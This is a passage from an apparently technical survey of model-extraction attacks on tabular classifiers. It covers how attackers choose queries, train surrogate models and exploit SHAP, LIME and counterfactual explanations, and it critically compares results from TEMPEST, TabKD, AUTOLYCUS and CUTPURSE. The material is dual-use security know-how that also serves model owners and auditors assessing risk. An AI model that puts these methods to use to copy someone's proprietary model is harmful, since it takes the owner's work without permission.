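Many models rescale each column before using it. Standardising subtracts the column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Min-max scaling maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. For incomes with a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 20 and a range of 0 to 200, standardising turns 30 into −1, and min-max scaling turns it into 0.15.

TEMPEST's attacker sends values in ordinary units and lets the service rescale them, so the attacker only has to choose how to rescale the rows for S. Tasumi and colleagues tried both kinds of scaling for the target and for S. Against a target that standardised its columns, S was consistently accurate when the attacker drew rows from means and variances and standardised them too. They conclude that S should use the same scaling as the target. The attacker doesn't know which scaling the target uses, but can train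 S with each on the same answers. The choice matters for neural networks but makes little difference to a decision tree, because rescaling a column moves the tree's thresholds by the same formula.

Tasumi and colleagues compared TEMPEST with a baseline that draws every value between 0 and 1 and treats it as already rescaled. The two attacks were about equally accurate on Adult and Diabetes, but TEMPEST was far ahead on Arrhythmia. However, the targets standardised their columns, so the range from 0 to 1 runs only from the mean to one standard deviation above it, which covers about 34% of a normally distributed column. If the baseline's values went into the target unchanged, it never tried a below-average value in any of Arrhythmia's 279 columns, and a baseline with a wider range might have come closer to TEMPEST.

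### A test with real medical statistics

Tasumi and colleagues also tried TEMPEST with statistics that an outsider could find. The target predicted diabetes from eight columns. They took the mean and variance of five columns (glucose, blood pressure, insulin, body mass index and age) from published medical studies, and drew values between 0 and 1 for the other three. The copy's accuracy was about 15 points lower, and its fidelity about 30 points lower, than with statistics from the dataset itself.

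Tasumi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the studies describing only patients who had diabetes. The queries therefore resembled diabetic patients, and the attacker also used the studies' figures to rescale S's inputs, so S misjudged people without the disease. They point out that S correctly identified every diabetic patient, but this is weak evidence of a good copy, since a model that predicted diabetes for everyone would do the same. They expect much better results from an attacker who also has figures for healthy people, but they did not test this.

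A model's owner could estimate this risk by repeating the test with only the statistics an outsider can find for the people the model serves. Statistics computed from the owner's records would make the attack look stronger than it is.

### Letting the labels guide the search

TEMPEST's rows don't depend on M's answers. An attacker could instead use early answers to decide where to look next. Unceta and colleagues compared four ways to choose rows for a target that returns only labels:

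- Uniform sampling.
- Boundary sampling. Draw uniform rows until the label changes, then bisect between the last two rows until they are almost touching. From there, walk along the boundary in small steps that cross from one side to the other. Half of the rows come from this procedure and half from uniform draws.
- Bayesian sampling. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the label at every point and how uncertain each estimate is. Query where the uncertainty is highest, with a bonus of up to 62.5% for points where the estimate falls between two classes.
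- Gradient sampling. Move existing rows along the copy's gradient, as Papernot and colleagues did with images.

Unceta and colleagues copied neural networks with five hidden neurons, trained on six tables. They trained four types of copy on up to a million rows from each sampling method, which gives 24 comparisons between any two methods. With large numbers of rows, uniform sampling did best. It beat boundary sampling in 8 comparisons and lost in 3, beat Bayesian sampling in 10 and lost in 1, and beat gradient sampling in 19 and lost none. The rest were ties.

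This result doesn't show that an attacker should sample uniformly, because the test rows were also uniform and so resembled the rows that uniform sampling used for training. A million rows is also far more than most attackers can send. Bayesian sampling improved fastest when there were few rows, and Unceta and colleagues consider it the most promising method, though it was by far the slowest to compute. They advise against uniform sampling when one class occupies a much smaller part of the space than the others.

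The best method also depended on the type of copy. Logistic regressions did well with boundary sampling, which produced many rows near the decision boundary. Decision trees did best with uniformly sampled rows, probably because a tree needs at least one row in a region to create a leaf for it.

Bayesian sampling has a weakness with three or more classes because the Gaussian process models class labels as numbers. Between a region of class 1 and a region of class 3, its estimate passes through 2, so it predicts class 2 where that class may not occur. The bonus for boundaries also falls to zero at that point, even though a boundary lies there.

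All four methods need a box to search in, and the experiments used real data to define it. Before sampling, Unceta and colleagues rescaled every column to have a mean of 0.5 and, assuming a normal distribution, about 99% of its values between 0 and 1. They then drew rows from that box. To do the same, an attacker would need each column's mean and standard deviation, the statistics that TEMPEST's attacker looks up. The box also covers a smaller share of real rows as columns are added. With 60 unrelated columns, as many as their widest table has, only about 55% of real rows would have every value inside it.

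### Copying in rounds

A million rows take a lot of memory and computing time. Statuto, Unceta and colleagues (2022), in *A Scalable and Efficient Iterative Method for Copying Machine Learning Classifiers*, build the copy in 30 rounds instead:

1. Draw 100 random rows, get M's labels and add them to the stored rows.
2. Discard stored rows that the copy has already learned, meaning that it gives M's label almost all the probability.
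3. Retrain the copy on the remaining rows, with a penalty for moving its parameters far from their values in the previous round.

Without the penalty, the copy gradually forgets the rows that step 2 discards. If the number of stored rows fails to shrink, the penalty halves so that the copy can adapt to new rows. Otherwise, the penalty grows by half.

They tested this on 58 public tables, with targets that included random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. On 53 tables, the copy's accuracy matched that of a copy trained on all 3,000 rows at once. It was worse on four and better on one. On average, the copy trained on 14% as many rows. This saves memory but not queries. Step 2 needs M's label to decide whether the copy has learned a row, so both methods send M about 3,000 rows. The researchers also tried several cut-offs for step 2 and reported the one with the best accuracy on real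 test rows, which an attacker without real rows could not do.

Their experiments come close to a label-only test of TEMPEST. They standardised each column and drew values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which amounts to giving TEMPEST's attacker each column's exact mean and variance. Some copies were nearly as accurate as the target. On a table about the energy efficiency of buildings, the target classified 97.4% of test rows correctly, and the copy trained on all the rows at once classified 96.2% correctly. But on 19 of the 58 tables, neither kind of copy matched the target's accuracy.

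One of the largest published accuracy gaps between a target and its copy is for Connect-4, a board game whose table has one column for each of the 42 squares. The target classified 87.5% of rows correctly and the copy 56%, so their fidelity on those rows was at most 68.5%. Each square is empty or holds one player's piece, and most values drawn from a bell curve match none of these states. This may explain the poor result, although Statuto and colleagues also mention that a copy may be too simple to reproduce the target's boundary.

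### Generating rows by entropy

An attacker can train a generator to produce the query rows, as data-free attacks on image models do, instead of fixing the distribution of rows in advance. *Do More with Less* (Jin, Yin and Tang, 2025) presents TabExtractor, a data-free attack designed to work on any type of tabular model. According to Pereira and colleagues, TabExtractor trains its generator to produce rows with high entropy, meaning their class is uncertain, and this is how it handles tree ensembles.

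Labels are enough if the generator raises the surrogate's entropy, which can be computed from the surrogate alone. Computing the target's entropy requires its predicted probabilities. A tree ensemble can't pass a gradient back to the generator, which suggests that TabExtractor uses the surrogate's entropy, but Pereira and colleagues don't specify this.

Pereira and colleagues criticise TabExtractor for mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of row. In the lender example, it could keep producing applicants with incomes near 30 and low debt, and the attacker would never find the debt limit. Pereira and colleagues propose a rival method, so they are not neutral, and they tested their own reimplementation of TabExtractor because Jin and colleagues released no code.

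### Covering every pair of columns

That rival method, TabKD, borrows the idea of covering pairs of columns from software testing. Most software faults appear when a few settings interact, so testers cover every pair of settings rather than every possible configuration. TabKD divides each column into eight intervals (bins). Adult has 14 columns, which make 91 pairs, and each pair has 8 × 8 = 64 combinations of bins, so there are 91 × 64 = 5,824 combinations to cover.

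Training has three stages:

1. **Warm-up.** Train S for 30 steps on uniform random rows and the target's probabilities, and store those rows.
2. **Learning the bins.** For 200 steps, move the edges of the bins so that the target's answers are similar within each bin and different between bins. A generator supplies rows for this, favouring those about which the target is uncertain. Then fix the edges.
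3. **Copying.** For 400 steps, train the generator to spread its rows evenly over the cells of every pair and to find rows on which S's probabilities differ most from the target's. Train S on a mixture of 90% new rows and 10% stored ones.

The lender's M shows how the second stage finds a threshold. Suppose incomes from 0 to 100 are split into two bins, and M's answers count as 0 for a refusal and 1 for an approval. If the edge between them is at 50, the average variance of the answers within the bins is 0.187. If it is at 30, M's actual income limit, the average variance falls to 0.168, because M refuses everyone in the lower bin. The remaining variance comes from the debt ratio.

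The third stage uses entropy to measure how evenly the rows are spread. For each pair of columns, TabKD calculates the share of rows in each of the 64 cells. The entropy of those shares is highest, at 6 bits, when every cell has 1/64 of the rows. A row can belong partly to two neighbouring bins, which makes the calculation smooth enough to train the generator.

Each row falls into one cell for every pair of columns, or 91 of the 5,824 cells at once, so covering pairs takes relatively few rows. A batch of 128 rows puts an average of two rows in each cell, however many columns there are. Covering triples takes more rows because each of the 364 triples from fourteen columns has 512 cells, and the same batch would reach at most a quarter of those cells. Attackers can therefore miss a rule that depends on three columns even when every pair is covered.

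Uniform sampling already covers pairs evenly if the bins have equal widths, because every cell has the same chance of receiving a row. TabKD adds learned bin edges. If the form accepts incomes up to 1,000, only 3% of uniformly sampled rows have an income below 30, but if a learned bin runs from 0 to 30, even coverage puts 12.5% of the rows there.

Spreading rows evenly across cells produces impossible rows, since the cell for applicants in their early twenties with 30 years of employment gets as many rows as any other. TabKD includes such rows to reach every combination that might reveal a rule, whereas TEMPEST generates rows that look more like real people, even though it misses unusual combinations. Which approach works better against a given service depends partly on whether its form rejects contradictory values.

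### How well TabKD did

Pereira and colleagues tested TabKD on four two-class tables: Adult, Credit (credit card defaults), Breast Cancer and Mushroom (edible or poisonous). They used four types of target on each table, and S was always a neural network with 32 hidden units. TabKD had the highest agreement with the target on test rows in 14 of the 16 settings. DivTheft, a 2023 attack that chooses queries by active learning, had the highest agreement in the other two, with 91.4% against TabKD's 91.0% for a neural network on Adult and 88.3% against 85.2% for a TabTransformer on Mushroom.

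The table shows agreement averaged over the four datasets. StealML is Pereira and colleagues' name for the attack by Tramèr and colleagues. Two more baselines, which use counterfactual explanations, scored lower on average.

| Target | TabKD | DivTheft | TabExtractor | StealML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 95.0% | 90.7% | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| Boosted trees | 87.3% | 79.5% | 79.4% | 79.1% |
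| Random forest | 88.6% | 73.0% | 76.3% | 72.7% |
| TabTransformer | 87.2% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 80.8% |

TabKD's average lead is largest on tree ensembles, whose rules often combine a few columns. These averages include the Credit and Mushroom datasets, where the agreement scores need rechecking against the accuracies reported beside them.

The comparison may also be unequal. Each baseline had 9,600 queries, but Pereira and colleagues don't give a total for TabKD. Its three stages add up to 630 steps with batches of 128 rows. If every step sent a new batch, TabKD would use about 80,000 queries, more than eight times as many as each baseline. An auditor comparing these methods for a service with a query limit would need to rerun them with the same number of queries.

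Pereira and colleagues also report that agreement rises as the generator visits more cells, and take this as support for covering pairs. But agreement and coverage both tend to rise as training continues and S sees more labels. Comparing runs that used equal numbers of queries and differed only in coverage would separate the effect of coverage from that of more labels.

In a more informative test, they replaced the learned bins with fixed ones of equal width and reran all 16 settings. The table gives the agreement in percent, with learned bins before the slash and fixed bins after it.

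| Target | Adult | Credit | Breast Cancer | Mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 92.0 / 87.0 | 97.0 / 91.0 | 95.6 / 93.0 | 96.5 / 96.0 |
| Boosted trees | 81.1 / 42.0 | 88.5 / 88.0 | 96.5 / 93.0 | 83.5 / 83.3 |
| Random forest | 84.4 / 58.9 | 88.2 / 88.2 | 93.9 / 88.6 | 91.1 / 91.0 |
| TabTransformer | 86.1 / 33.0 | 87.1 / 86.6 | 90.4 / 90.7 | 85.2 / 87.4 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from Adult, where learned bins raised agreement by an average of 31 points. On the other three tables the average gain was 1.4 points, and fixed bins did better in two of the TabTransformer settings. The gain on Adult may be so large because columns such as capital gains are zero for most people and very large for a few, so equal-width bins put almost everyone in the same bin.

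Two of the scores for fixed bins on Adult are below 50%. With two classes, reversing every answer that S gives would raise a score of 33% to 67%. Scores that low suggest that training failed in those runs, so they are a poor guide to how much the bin edges matter when training succeeds.

All of TabKD's results come from targets that returned probabilities, so they are not evidence about label-only attacks. Parts of the method would still work with labels. The attacker could compute the variance within bins from 0s and 1s, as in the lender example, and could measure disagreement by how low a probability S assigns to M's label. But the search for rows where the target is uncertain would stop working, because a label doesn't show how certain the target is. The attacker would have to find the boundaries another way, for example by bisecting between rows with different labels, and those queries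 would count against the same query budget.

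## What kind of surrogate is trained, and how?

After collecting D_S, the attacker chooses what kind of model to train on it. Each family of models can produce only certain shapes of decision boundary, and if none of them is close to the target's boundary, fidelity stays limited however many labels the attacker collects.

The lender that uses logistic regression has an income cut-off that rises steadily from 20 at a debt ratio of 0 to 70 at a ratio of 1. A decision tree splits on one column at a time, so it can only approximate this sloping line with a staircase. If incomes run from 0 to 100, a staircase with k equal steps disagrees with the target on 12.5/k percent of rows drawn uniformly. Getting below 1% takes 13 steps, or 26 leaves, while a logistic regression needs three numbers. A logistic regression copying M is a worse mismatch, because M's approvals fill a block with a corner and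 no straight line agrees with M on more than about 91% of rows drawn uniformly.

Unceta and colleagues trained three types of copy on a million synthetic rows per target, using only the target's predicted labels. The table shows how often each copy agreed with its target on the original data. The linear support vector machine in the last two rows has a straight boundary, like a logistic regression.

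| Data | Target | Decision tree | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | neural network | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Iris | random forest | 98% | 98% | 70% |
| Musk 1 | linear support vector machine | 54% | 68% | 99% |
| Musk 2 | linear support vector machine | 50% | 56% | 100% |

Both Musk tables have two classes, so the trees did about as well as guessing. Unceta and colleagues suggest that a million rows are too few for tables with so many columns, but the logistic regressions learned almost perfectly from the same number. The trees probably failed largely because they are poorly suited to a sloping boundary.

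### Does the same family guarantee a good copy?

AUTOLYCUS (Oksuz et al.) and CUTPURSE (Magara et al.) train S in the target's own family, which removes this kind of error but doesn't guarantee high fidelity. On a table of handwritten digits with 16 numeric columns and ten classes, CUTPURSE's copies after 1,000 queries agreed with a logistic regression on 86.1% of test rows, with a random forest on 73.4% and with a decision tree on only 49.6%. The attack uses the returned probabilities only to filter up to 15 of those queries, so S learned almost entirely from labels.

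Errors in early splits probably explain the single tree's low score. Nearest-neighbour models are hard to copy for a different reason. They classify a row by the stored rows closest to it, and the attacker's stored rows differ from the owner's. CUTPURSE's copy of a nearest-neighbour model agreed with the original on 68.9% of the same test rows.

Pereira and colleagues instead use the same 32-unit neural network to copy every target. On average, it agreed with neural network targets on 95.0% of test rows, but with boosted trees (XGBoost), random forests and TabTransformer on only 87% to 89%. It would be easy to read this as the cost of a family mismatch, but the experiment leaves other explanations open:

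- The gap depends on the table. On Adult, agreement was about ten points higher for the neural network target than for boosted trees, but on Breast Cancer it was slightly lower.
- TabTransformer is itself a neural network, yet it was as hard to copy as the tree ensembles. The targets may simply differ in how complicated their boundaries are, and 32 units may be too few for some of them.
- The surrogate learned from probabilities, and tree ensembles usually give probabilities closer to 0 and 1, which carry less information about nearby boundaries. To compensate, Pereira and colleagues flattened the probabilities by a different amount for each type of target, so the training differed too.

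Pereira and colleagues did not compare a random forest surrogate with a 32-unit network trained on the same labels from a random forest target. That comparison would directly measure how much fidelity drops when the surrogate is a different type of model from the target.

A model's owner may accept a copy that sometimes disagrees with the original if people can read the copy. Unceta and colleagues copied boosted trees that predicted mortgage default into a single decision tree, which agreed with the boosted trees on about 91% of the original data. The copy classified 74% of applicants correctly, compared with 69% for a tree trained directly on the true outcomes. A model that always predicted repayment would have been more accurate than either tree, since 77% of the applicants repaid.

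### Learning from a target that never contradicts itself

When the labels come from a deterministic target M, the surrogate S should fit all of them, because it has to reproduce even M's mistakes. In ordinary training, a model that fits every outcome exactly has fitted noise as well as patterns, so people restrict its flexibility and check it on held-out rows.

A flexible enough surrogate can match M on every row of D_S, so any remaining error is on other rows. Unceta and colleagues argue that, in theory, this error can shrink towards zero as M labels more rows.

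Many surrogates fit every label in a finite D_S, and Unceta and colleagues recommend the simplest of them. They demonstrate this on a support vector machine with a curved boundary, starting with a very flexible one and reducing its flexibility until its error on D_S changes by more than 0.0001. Ordinary training needs validation data to set the flexibility because the lowest achievable error is unknown in advance. In copying, that error is zero, so the attacker can set the flexibility during training.

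Statuto and colleagues instead start with a simple copy and make it more flexible in stages until it fits, which for a neural network means training it longer. They also assume that any uncertainty left in the copy comes from the copy itself, since M's labels contain no noise.

The argument assumes that S can represent M's boundary, which is false when S is a straight line and the boundary has a corner. It also assumes unlimited labels, which an attacker doesn't have. With only a few labels, choosing the simplest surrogate doesn't help, because the simplest one that fits them has no debt rule unless a label in D_S requires one.

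The labels are also consistent only while M stays the same. If the lender retrains M during the attack, D_S will contain labels from two different classifiers. The attacker can check for this by resending a few old rows, which uses one query per row.

### Replacing labels with distances

Jiménez and Pujol (2026), in *Smoothing the Black-Box*, use labels alone to estimate each row's distance from the boundary and train S to predict it. For a target with two classes, written as +1 and −1, the training value for a row x is

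ℓ(x) = M(x) · ξ(x)^α

Here ξ(x) is the distance from x to the nearest row with the opposite label, and α controls how much the distance counts. The value is the label when α is 0 and the full signed distance when α is 1. S becomes a regression model, which predicts a number instead of a class, and the sign of that number gives the label.

Suppose the attacker divides M's incomes by 100 so that both columns run from 0 to 1. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt ratio of 0.3 is 0.3 from the income limit and 0.1 from the debt limit, so the signed distance is +0.1, the smaller of the two. An applicant with an income of 20 and a ratio of 0.2 gets −0.1. As income rises from 29.9 to 30.1 at a ratio of 0.2, the label jumps from −1 to +1, but the signed distance only rises from −0.001 to +0.001. Jiménez and Pujol prove that with α at 1, the signed distances of two rows never differ by more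 than twice the distance between the rows. Neural networks fit such gradual changes more easily than jumps.

Estimating the distances takes extra queries, and the paper gives two methods.

1. **One row at a time.** Send m random points from a ball around the row, move to the closest point with a different label, and search again in a smaller ball around that point. For n rows and r rounds, this takes n(rm + 1) queries. With 1,000 rows, 100 points and five rounds, that is 501,000.
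2. **In clusters.** Choose some centres and send a small inner cloud and a larger outer cloud of points around each one. The distance for each inner point is the distance to the closest outer point with a different label. With 100 centres, each with ten inner and 100 outer points, 1,000 training rows take 11,000 queries.

If no point has a different label, both methods record the largest distance they searched.

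Jiménez and Pujol designed the technique for owners who can easily query their models. They compare copies by the number of training rows, not queries, so the comparison is unsuitable for judging attacks. In the cluster example, an attacker could train on 11,000 labelled rows after obtaining only 1,000 distances.

Even by their standards, the results are mixed. The table shows the share of uniform rows on which a medium-sized neural network disagreed with a boosted-tree target, so lower is better. The distances come from the cluster method with α = 1.

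| Data | Columns | Trained on distances | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping groups (artificial) | 2 | 0.94% | 0.57% |
| Two spirals (artificial) | 2 | 1.25% | 1.55% |
| Irregular blobs (artificial) | 2 | 4.96% | 6.57% |
| Rice | 7 | 3.02% | 2.85% |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 6.27% | 5.08% |
| Mines vs Rocks | 60 | 15.04% | 8.74% |

Training on distances to the boundary helped on the two artificial tables with complicated boundaries. On the three real tables, plain labels gave the highest fidelity for every combination of target and copy, whether the target was a random forest, boosted trees or a neural network. This may be because distances are hard to estimate in many dimensions, where few random points fall in the direction of the nearest boundary. The copies' average error in predicting distance was at most 0.04 on the two-column tables and at least 0.44 on Mines vs Rocks.

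Averaged over all tables and targets, neural network copies trained on full distances with a million rows had a disagreement rate 4% to 8% higher than copies trained on labels. For boosted-tree copies the rate was 60% higher, which Jiménez and Pujol attribute to those models' limited ability to fit smooth values. With the best α above 0, neural networks disagreed with their targets 2% to 4% less often than label-trained copies, but boosted trees still disagreed 14% more often. An attacker would have to find the best α without seeing these disagreement rates.

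The neural network copies did predict the true labels better, making 7% to 17% fewer mistakes when α was 1. Distances smooth out small irregularities in M's boundary, some of them caused by overfitting. This helps someone who wants an accurate model, but an attacker copying M's exact decisions needs to keep those irregularities. Jiménez and Pujol also report higher fidelity with small or moderate numbers of training rows, which would interest an attacker more if it held for equal numbers of queries.

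### Preparing the rows for training

**Encoding categories.** Oksuz and colleagues' AUTOLYCUS replaces each category with an integer. If owner, tenant and other become 1, 2 and 3, a linear surrogate has to treat tenants as halfway between the other two groups, so it can't copy a target that refuses only tenants. One-hot encoding gives each category its own weight, which lets the surrogate copy that target, as well as a linear target that used integers. The extra weights may take more labels to learn. Trees cope better with integers because they can isolate tenants with two splits, but Magara and colleagues point out that a split between 1 and 2 reflects only the arbitrary order of the codes.

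**Scaling.** Neural networks are sensitive to the scale of their inputs, as the TEMPEST experiments showed, and signed distances are even more sensitive. For an applicant with an income of 31 thousand and a debt ratio of 0.1, the nearest limit on the 0-to-1 scale is the income limit, 0.01 away. If income is left in thousands, the income limit is 1 away and the debt limit is 0.3 away, so the method would measure the distance to the wrong limit.

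**Class balance.** M approves 28% of uniform rows, so 1,000 such queries return about 280 approvals and 720 refusals. Oksuz and colleagues warn that common classes can dominate D_S and lead to poor predictions for rare ones, so AUTOLYCUS sets a minimum and a maximum number of rows per class. With a maximum of 500, the attacker would discard 220 of the refusals. The attacker could instead keep every row and give each approval about 2.6 times the weight of a refusal. Weighting matters most when S can't fit every label, because it determines which mistakes S makes. If real applicants are mostly refused, giving the two classes equal weight could lower fidelity on D_N.

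Unceta and colleagues balance their synthetic sets by generating rows until each class has the required number. This is practical for the model's owner, but it could take an attacker too many queries. If M approved one uniformly sampled row in 10,000, collecting 500 approvals would take about five million queries, so an attacker would do better to search around an approval they already have.

### Choosing settings without D_N

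The attacker still has to choose the family, the encoding, the class weights and, for signed distances, α, all without using D_N. Oksuz and colleagues describe cross-validation on the queried rows, which needs no further queries:

1. Divide D_S into, say, five parts.
2. Train each candidate on four parts and count how often it matches M's labels on the fifth. Repeat until every part has served as the test once.
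3. Keep the candidate with the highest agreement and retrain it on all of D_S.

If 1,000 queries are altered copies of ten real applicants, a random split puts near-copies of the same applicant in both the training and test parts, and a surrogate that memorises them will look better than it is. Keeping all versions of an applicant in the same part avoids this. Rows from the same bisection are also near-copies and should stay together.

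The cross-validation score can't replace fidelity on D_N, because the setting that does best on the attacker's queries may not do best on customer data. Small differences between settings may also be due to chance, although comparing them on the same rows reduces this risk.

### Pretrained tabular models as surrogates

TabPFN could remove much of this work, since it predicts from labelled rows without training or tuning. In *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2*, Ye, Liu and Chao (2025) tested it on 261 small and medium-sized tables, and it had the best result on 25%, compared with 14% for the runner-up. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 classification tables and XGBoost averaged 0.828. Both comparisons measure how well the models predict true outcomes, so they are only indirect evidence about fidelity.

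TabPFN also has size limits. The version Ye and colleagues tested is meant for at most 10,000 rows, 500 columns and ten classes. LoMime's targets have 30 or 100 classes, and its largest attacks used a million queries. On 18 tables with at least 2,000 columns, TabPFN ranked below logistic regression on average. It also doesn't necessarily reproduce the labels of its context rows, whereas a fully grown tree reproduces its training labels whenever identical rows have identical labels.

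No published extraction attack appears to use a TabPFN-type model as its surrogate. The closest work, *TabDistill* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2025), instead uses TabPFN, which has about 11 million parameters, to generate the weights of a neural network with about 1,000. With fewer than ten labelled rows, these small networks did better than ordinary neural networks, XGBoost and logistic regression trained on the same rows. The technique might help an attacker who can make very few queries, but Dissanayake and Dutta trained on true labels and did not try to copy a target.

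## Do explanations returned with the label help the attacker?

Many services return an explanation along with the label. EU data protection law requires one for some automated decisions that seriously affect people, and the large cloud platforms offer tools that generate them. Explanations give the attacker extra information with every query, but some kinds contain little that the attacker couldn't work out alone.

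Suppose M, the lender's classifier, refuses an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt ratio of 0.6. The service could explain the refusal in any of these ways:

- **SHAP** gives each column a signed share of the decision. Among applicants drawn uniformly, with incomes up to 100, M approves 28%, so a refusal is 0.28 below the average. SHAP attributes −0.34 to the debt ratio and +0.06 to income, which add up to −0.28.
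- **LIME** divides each numeric column into bins, gets M's answers for altered copies of the row and fits a linear model to them. It returns a weight for each bin that the row falls into, such as "debt ratio between 0.50 and 0.75". By default, the bin edges are quartiles, the values that divide a sorted column of background data into four equal parts.
- **A counterfactual** is the nearest row that gets a different label. If incomes are divided by 100 so that both columns run from 0 to 1, the nearest approved applicant has an income of 60 and a debt ratio of 0.4.

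The SHAP values show that debt caused the refusal, but they would be the same for a ratio of 0.9, so they don't help locate the limit. LIME's edges come from the background data, even though they look like limits. Only the counterfactual contains M's limit of 0.4.

### How AUTOLYCUS uses explanations

AUTOLYCUS uses SHAP or LIME to decide which rows to send next. It needs the label and the explanation but no probabilities. The attacker starts with a queue of one real row per class with LIME, or five with SHAP, and repeats four steps:

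1. Send the next row in the queue to M.
2. Pick the three columns with the most weight in the explanation.
3. Make new rows that each change one of those columns. With LIME, the new value is just beyond an edge of the bin. With SHAP, it is the current value plus or minus a fixed step, roughly the column's standard deviation.
4. Add the new rows to the end of the queue, leaving out duplicates and impossible values.

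The attacker stops when the budget runs out or every class has enough rows, then trains S on the labels.

For the refused applicant, the attacker uses LIME's bin edges to try debt ratios of 0.49 and 0.76, and M refuses both. The bin containing 0.49 starts at 0.25, so the attacker next tries 0.24, which M approves. This crosses the debt limit in two steps, while moving by 0.01 at a time would take 20.

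Oksuz and colleagues report that 1,000 queries gave 93.7% agreement with a decision tree on the Adult census table, where an exact copy using leaf identifiers took 18,323 queries. For a logistic regression on the same table, 1,000 queries gave 99.8% agreement, while solving equations took 1,485 queries. These agreement scores are inflated because they come from the best refits. The perfect scores on the Iris flower table were measured on only about 22 test rows.

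Oksuz and colleagues also said that AUTOLYCUS needed 6.4 times fewer queries than equation solving on a breast cancer table, but the equation-solving figure, 644, was for Iris. In *SoK*, a later review of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) concede that no direct ratio can be established for the breast cancer table.

In their review, Oksuz and colleagues also point out that one explanation request can involve many evaluations of the model. LIME, for example, runs M on every altered copy of the row, so an attacker who makes one request gets a summary of many answers. They recommend reporting both the number of requests and the number of evaluations, and argue that the right baseline is the same attacker with the same data and budget but no explanations.

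### Which part of the explanation helps?

Magara and colleagues ran that kind of comparison in their CUTPURSE paper, using six tables and five types of target: logistic regression, naive Bayes (which treats columns as independent within each class), nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. The attacker had 1,000 queries for each of the 30 combinations, except on the breast cancer table, where it had 100.

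In the first test, three randomly chosen columns replaced the three that SHAP ranked highest. Compared with the random columns, SHAP's ranking lowered fidelity by an average of 0.16 percentage points, with a 95% interval for the change of −1.77 to +1.35. The effect varied widely even within one table. On Mushroom, SHAP's ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for a decision tree and lowered it by 11.2 for a logistic regression. LIME's ranking lowered fidelity by 0.64 points on average.

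One possible reason is that an attacker who follows the ranking keeps changing the same columns, while random choice spreads the queries over more of them. In AUTOLYCUS's own experiments on Adult, the copy of a logistic regression reached only 77% agreement when the attacker changed the top column alone, but 95% with the top five.

Stepping from one of LIME's bin edges instead of from the current value raised fidelity by 6.66 points on average, with an interval from 2.70 to 11.14. Most of the gain came from two tables. On Crop, which matches growing conditions to 17 crops, the gains ranged from 15 to 41 points. On the table of handwritten digits, they reached 19 points.

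Some of these gains may come from replacing a badly scaled step. The attacker without edges moved each column by exactly one unit, which is tiny for a humidity reading of 91.71 and usually impossible for a debt ratio.

The bin edges in LIME's explanations are quartiles of the background data, so they don't depend on the classifier. Two lenders with opposite rules would get the same edges if they gave LIME the same background data. An attacker with a few rows from the population behind that data can therefore estimate the edges without any explanations.

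Magara and colleagues compared the service's edges with edges computed from the attacker's own data, a tenth of each table, on the 12 combinations where the service's edges had clearly helped. The attacker's edges did 0.71 points better on average, even though this choice of combinations should, if anything, have favoured the service. One row per class was enough on Crop, where the attacker's edges raised fidelity for logistic regression by 40.7 points and the service's raised it by 40.9. The digits table needed more rows, since one per class gave only 12.9 of the 18.6 points.

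When the attacker had rows from only 6 of the 17 crops or 4 of the 10 digits, the service's edges gave 5.4 points higher fidelity than the attacker's own. The missing rows had a larger effect, lowering fidelity by about 20 points on their own.

### CUTPURSE: an attack without explanations

CUTPURSE builds on this result. The attacker computes quartiles from their own rows, then sends queries in three phases. The first spreads up to 15 queries over points away from the starting rows, and the second runs up to ten bisections between rows with different labels. The third uses the remaining queries to run AUTOLYCUS's loop, with randomly chosen columns and the attacker's own bin edges.

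CUTPURSE's first two phases use at most 95 queries of a 1,000-query budget, but they can use 55 of a 100-query budget. With only 100 queries, CUTPURSE sometimes does worse than AUTOLYCUS. In the examples Magara and colleagues give, it is ahead once the budget reaches 250 queries.

The table shows the percentage of held-out rows on which the copy and the target agreed. The attacks in the first four score columns use the same basic loop and differ only in how the attacker chooses features and bin edges.

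| Table and target | Random columns, no edges | LIME ranking, no edges | LIME ranking and edges (AUTOLYCUS) | Random columns, own edges | CUTPURSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, logistic regression | 38.9 | 39.5 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 91.6 |
| Crop, decision tree | 40.0 | 39.7 | 77.6 | 77.9 | 89.9 |
| Crop, naive Bayes | 57.5 | 56.0 | 80.9 | 72.7 | 75.4 |
| Digits, random forest | 47.6 | 50.5 | 51.2 | 56.7 | 73.4 |
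| Nursery, nearest neighbours | 69.0 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| Mushroom, random forest | 66.8 | 81.5 | 80.7 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Average of all 30 | 68.8 | 69.6 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 80.1 |

For logistic regression on Crop, the bin edges account for most of the gain, and the attacker's own edges work as well as LIME's. The first two phases of CUTPURSE add another nine points. Returning LIME's weights without its bin edges would stop AUTOLYCUS from doing well on Crop, but it wouldn't stop CUTPURSE. On the four tables with numeric columns, CUTPURSE's fidelity was 6.9 points higher than AUTOLYCUS's with edges and 16.3 points higher than AUTOLYCUS's without them.

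On the two tables with only categorical columns, CUTPURSE did 2.5 points worse than AUTOLYCUS. Quartiles mean little there, because they fall between arbitrary integer codes. LIME's ranking may still be useful on such tables, since it raised fidelity by an average of 3.8 points over their ten combinations when neither attacker had edges. But that gain may be due to chance, because SHAP's ranking lowered fidelity by 1.1 points on the same ten, and LIME's raised it by only 0.3 when both attackers had edges.

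These results apply only partly to services that return just labels, because every published CUTPURSE score includes the first phase's filter, which uses M's probabilities. The results also depend on S being from the same model family as M.

### Why counterfactuals reveal more

A counterfactual gives the attacker a point on M's boundary, which would otherwise take a bisection to find. If it is the nearest one to the applicant, every closer row must have the same label as the applicant. The refused applicant above is 0.2 from the nearest approved row, so M must refuse everyone within 0.2 of them, which is 12.6% of all possible applicants.

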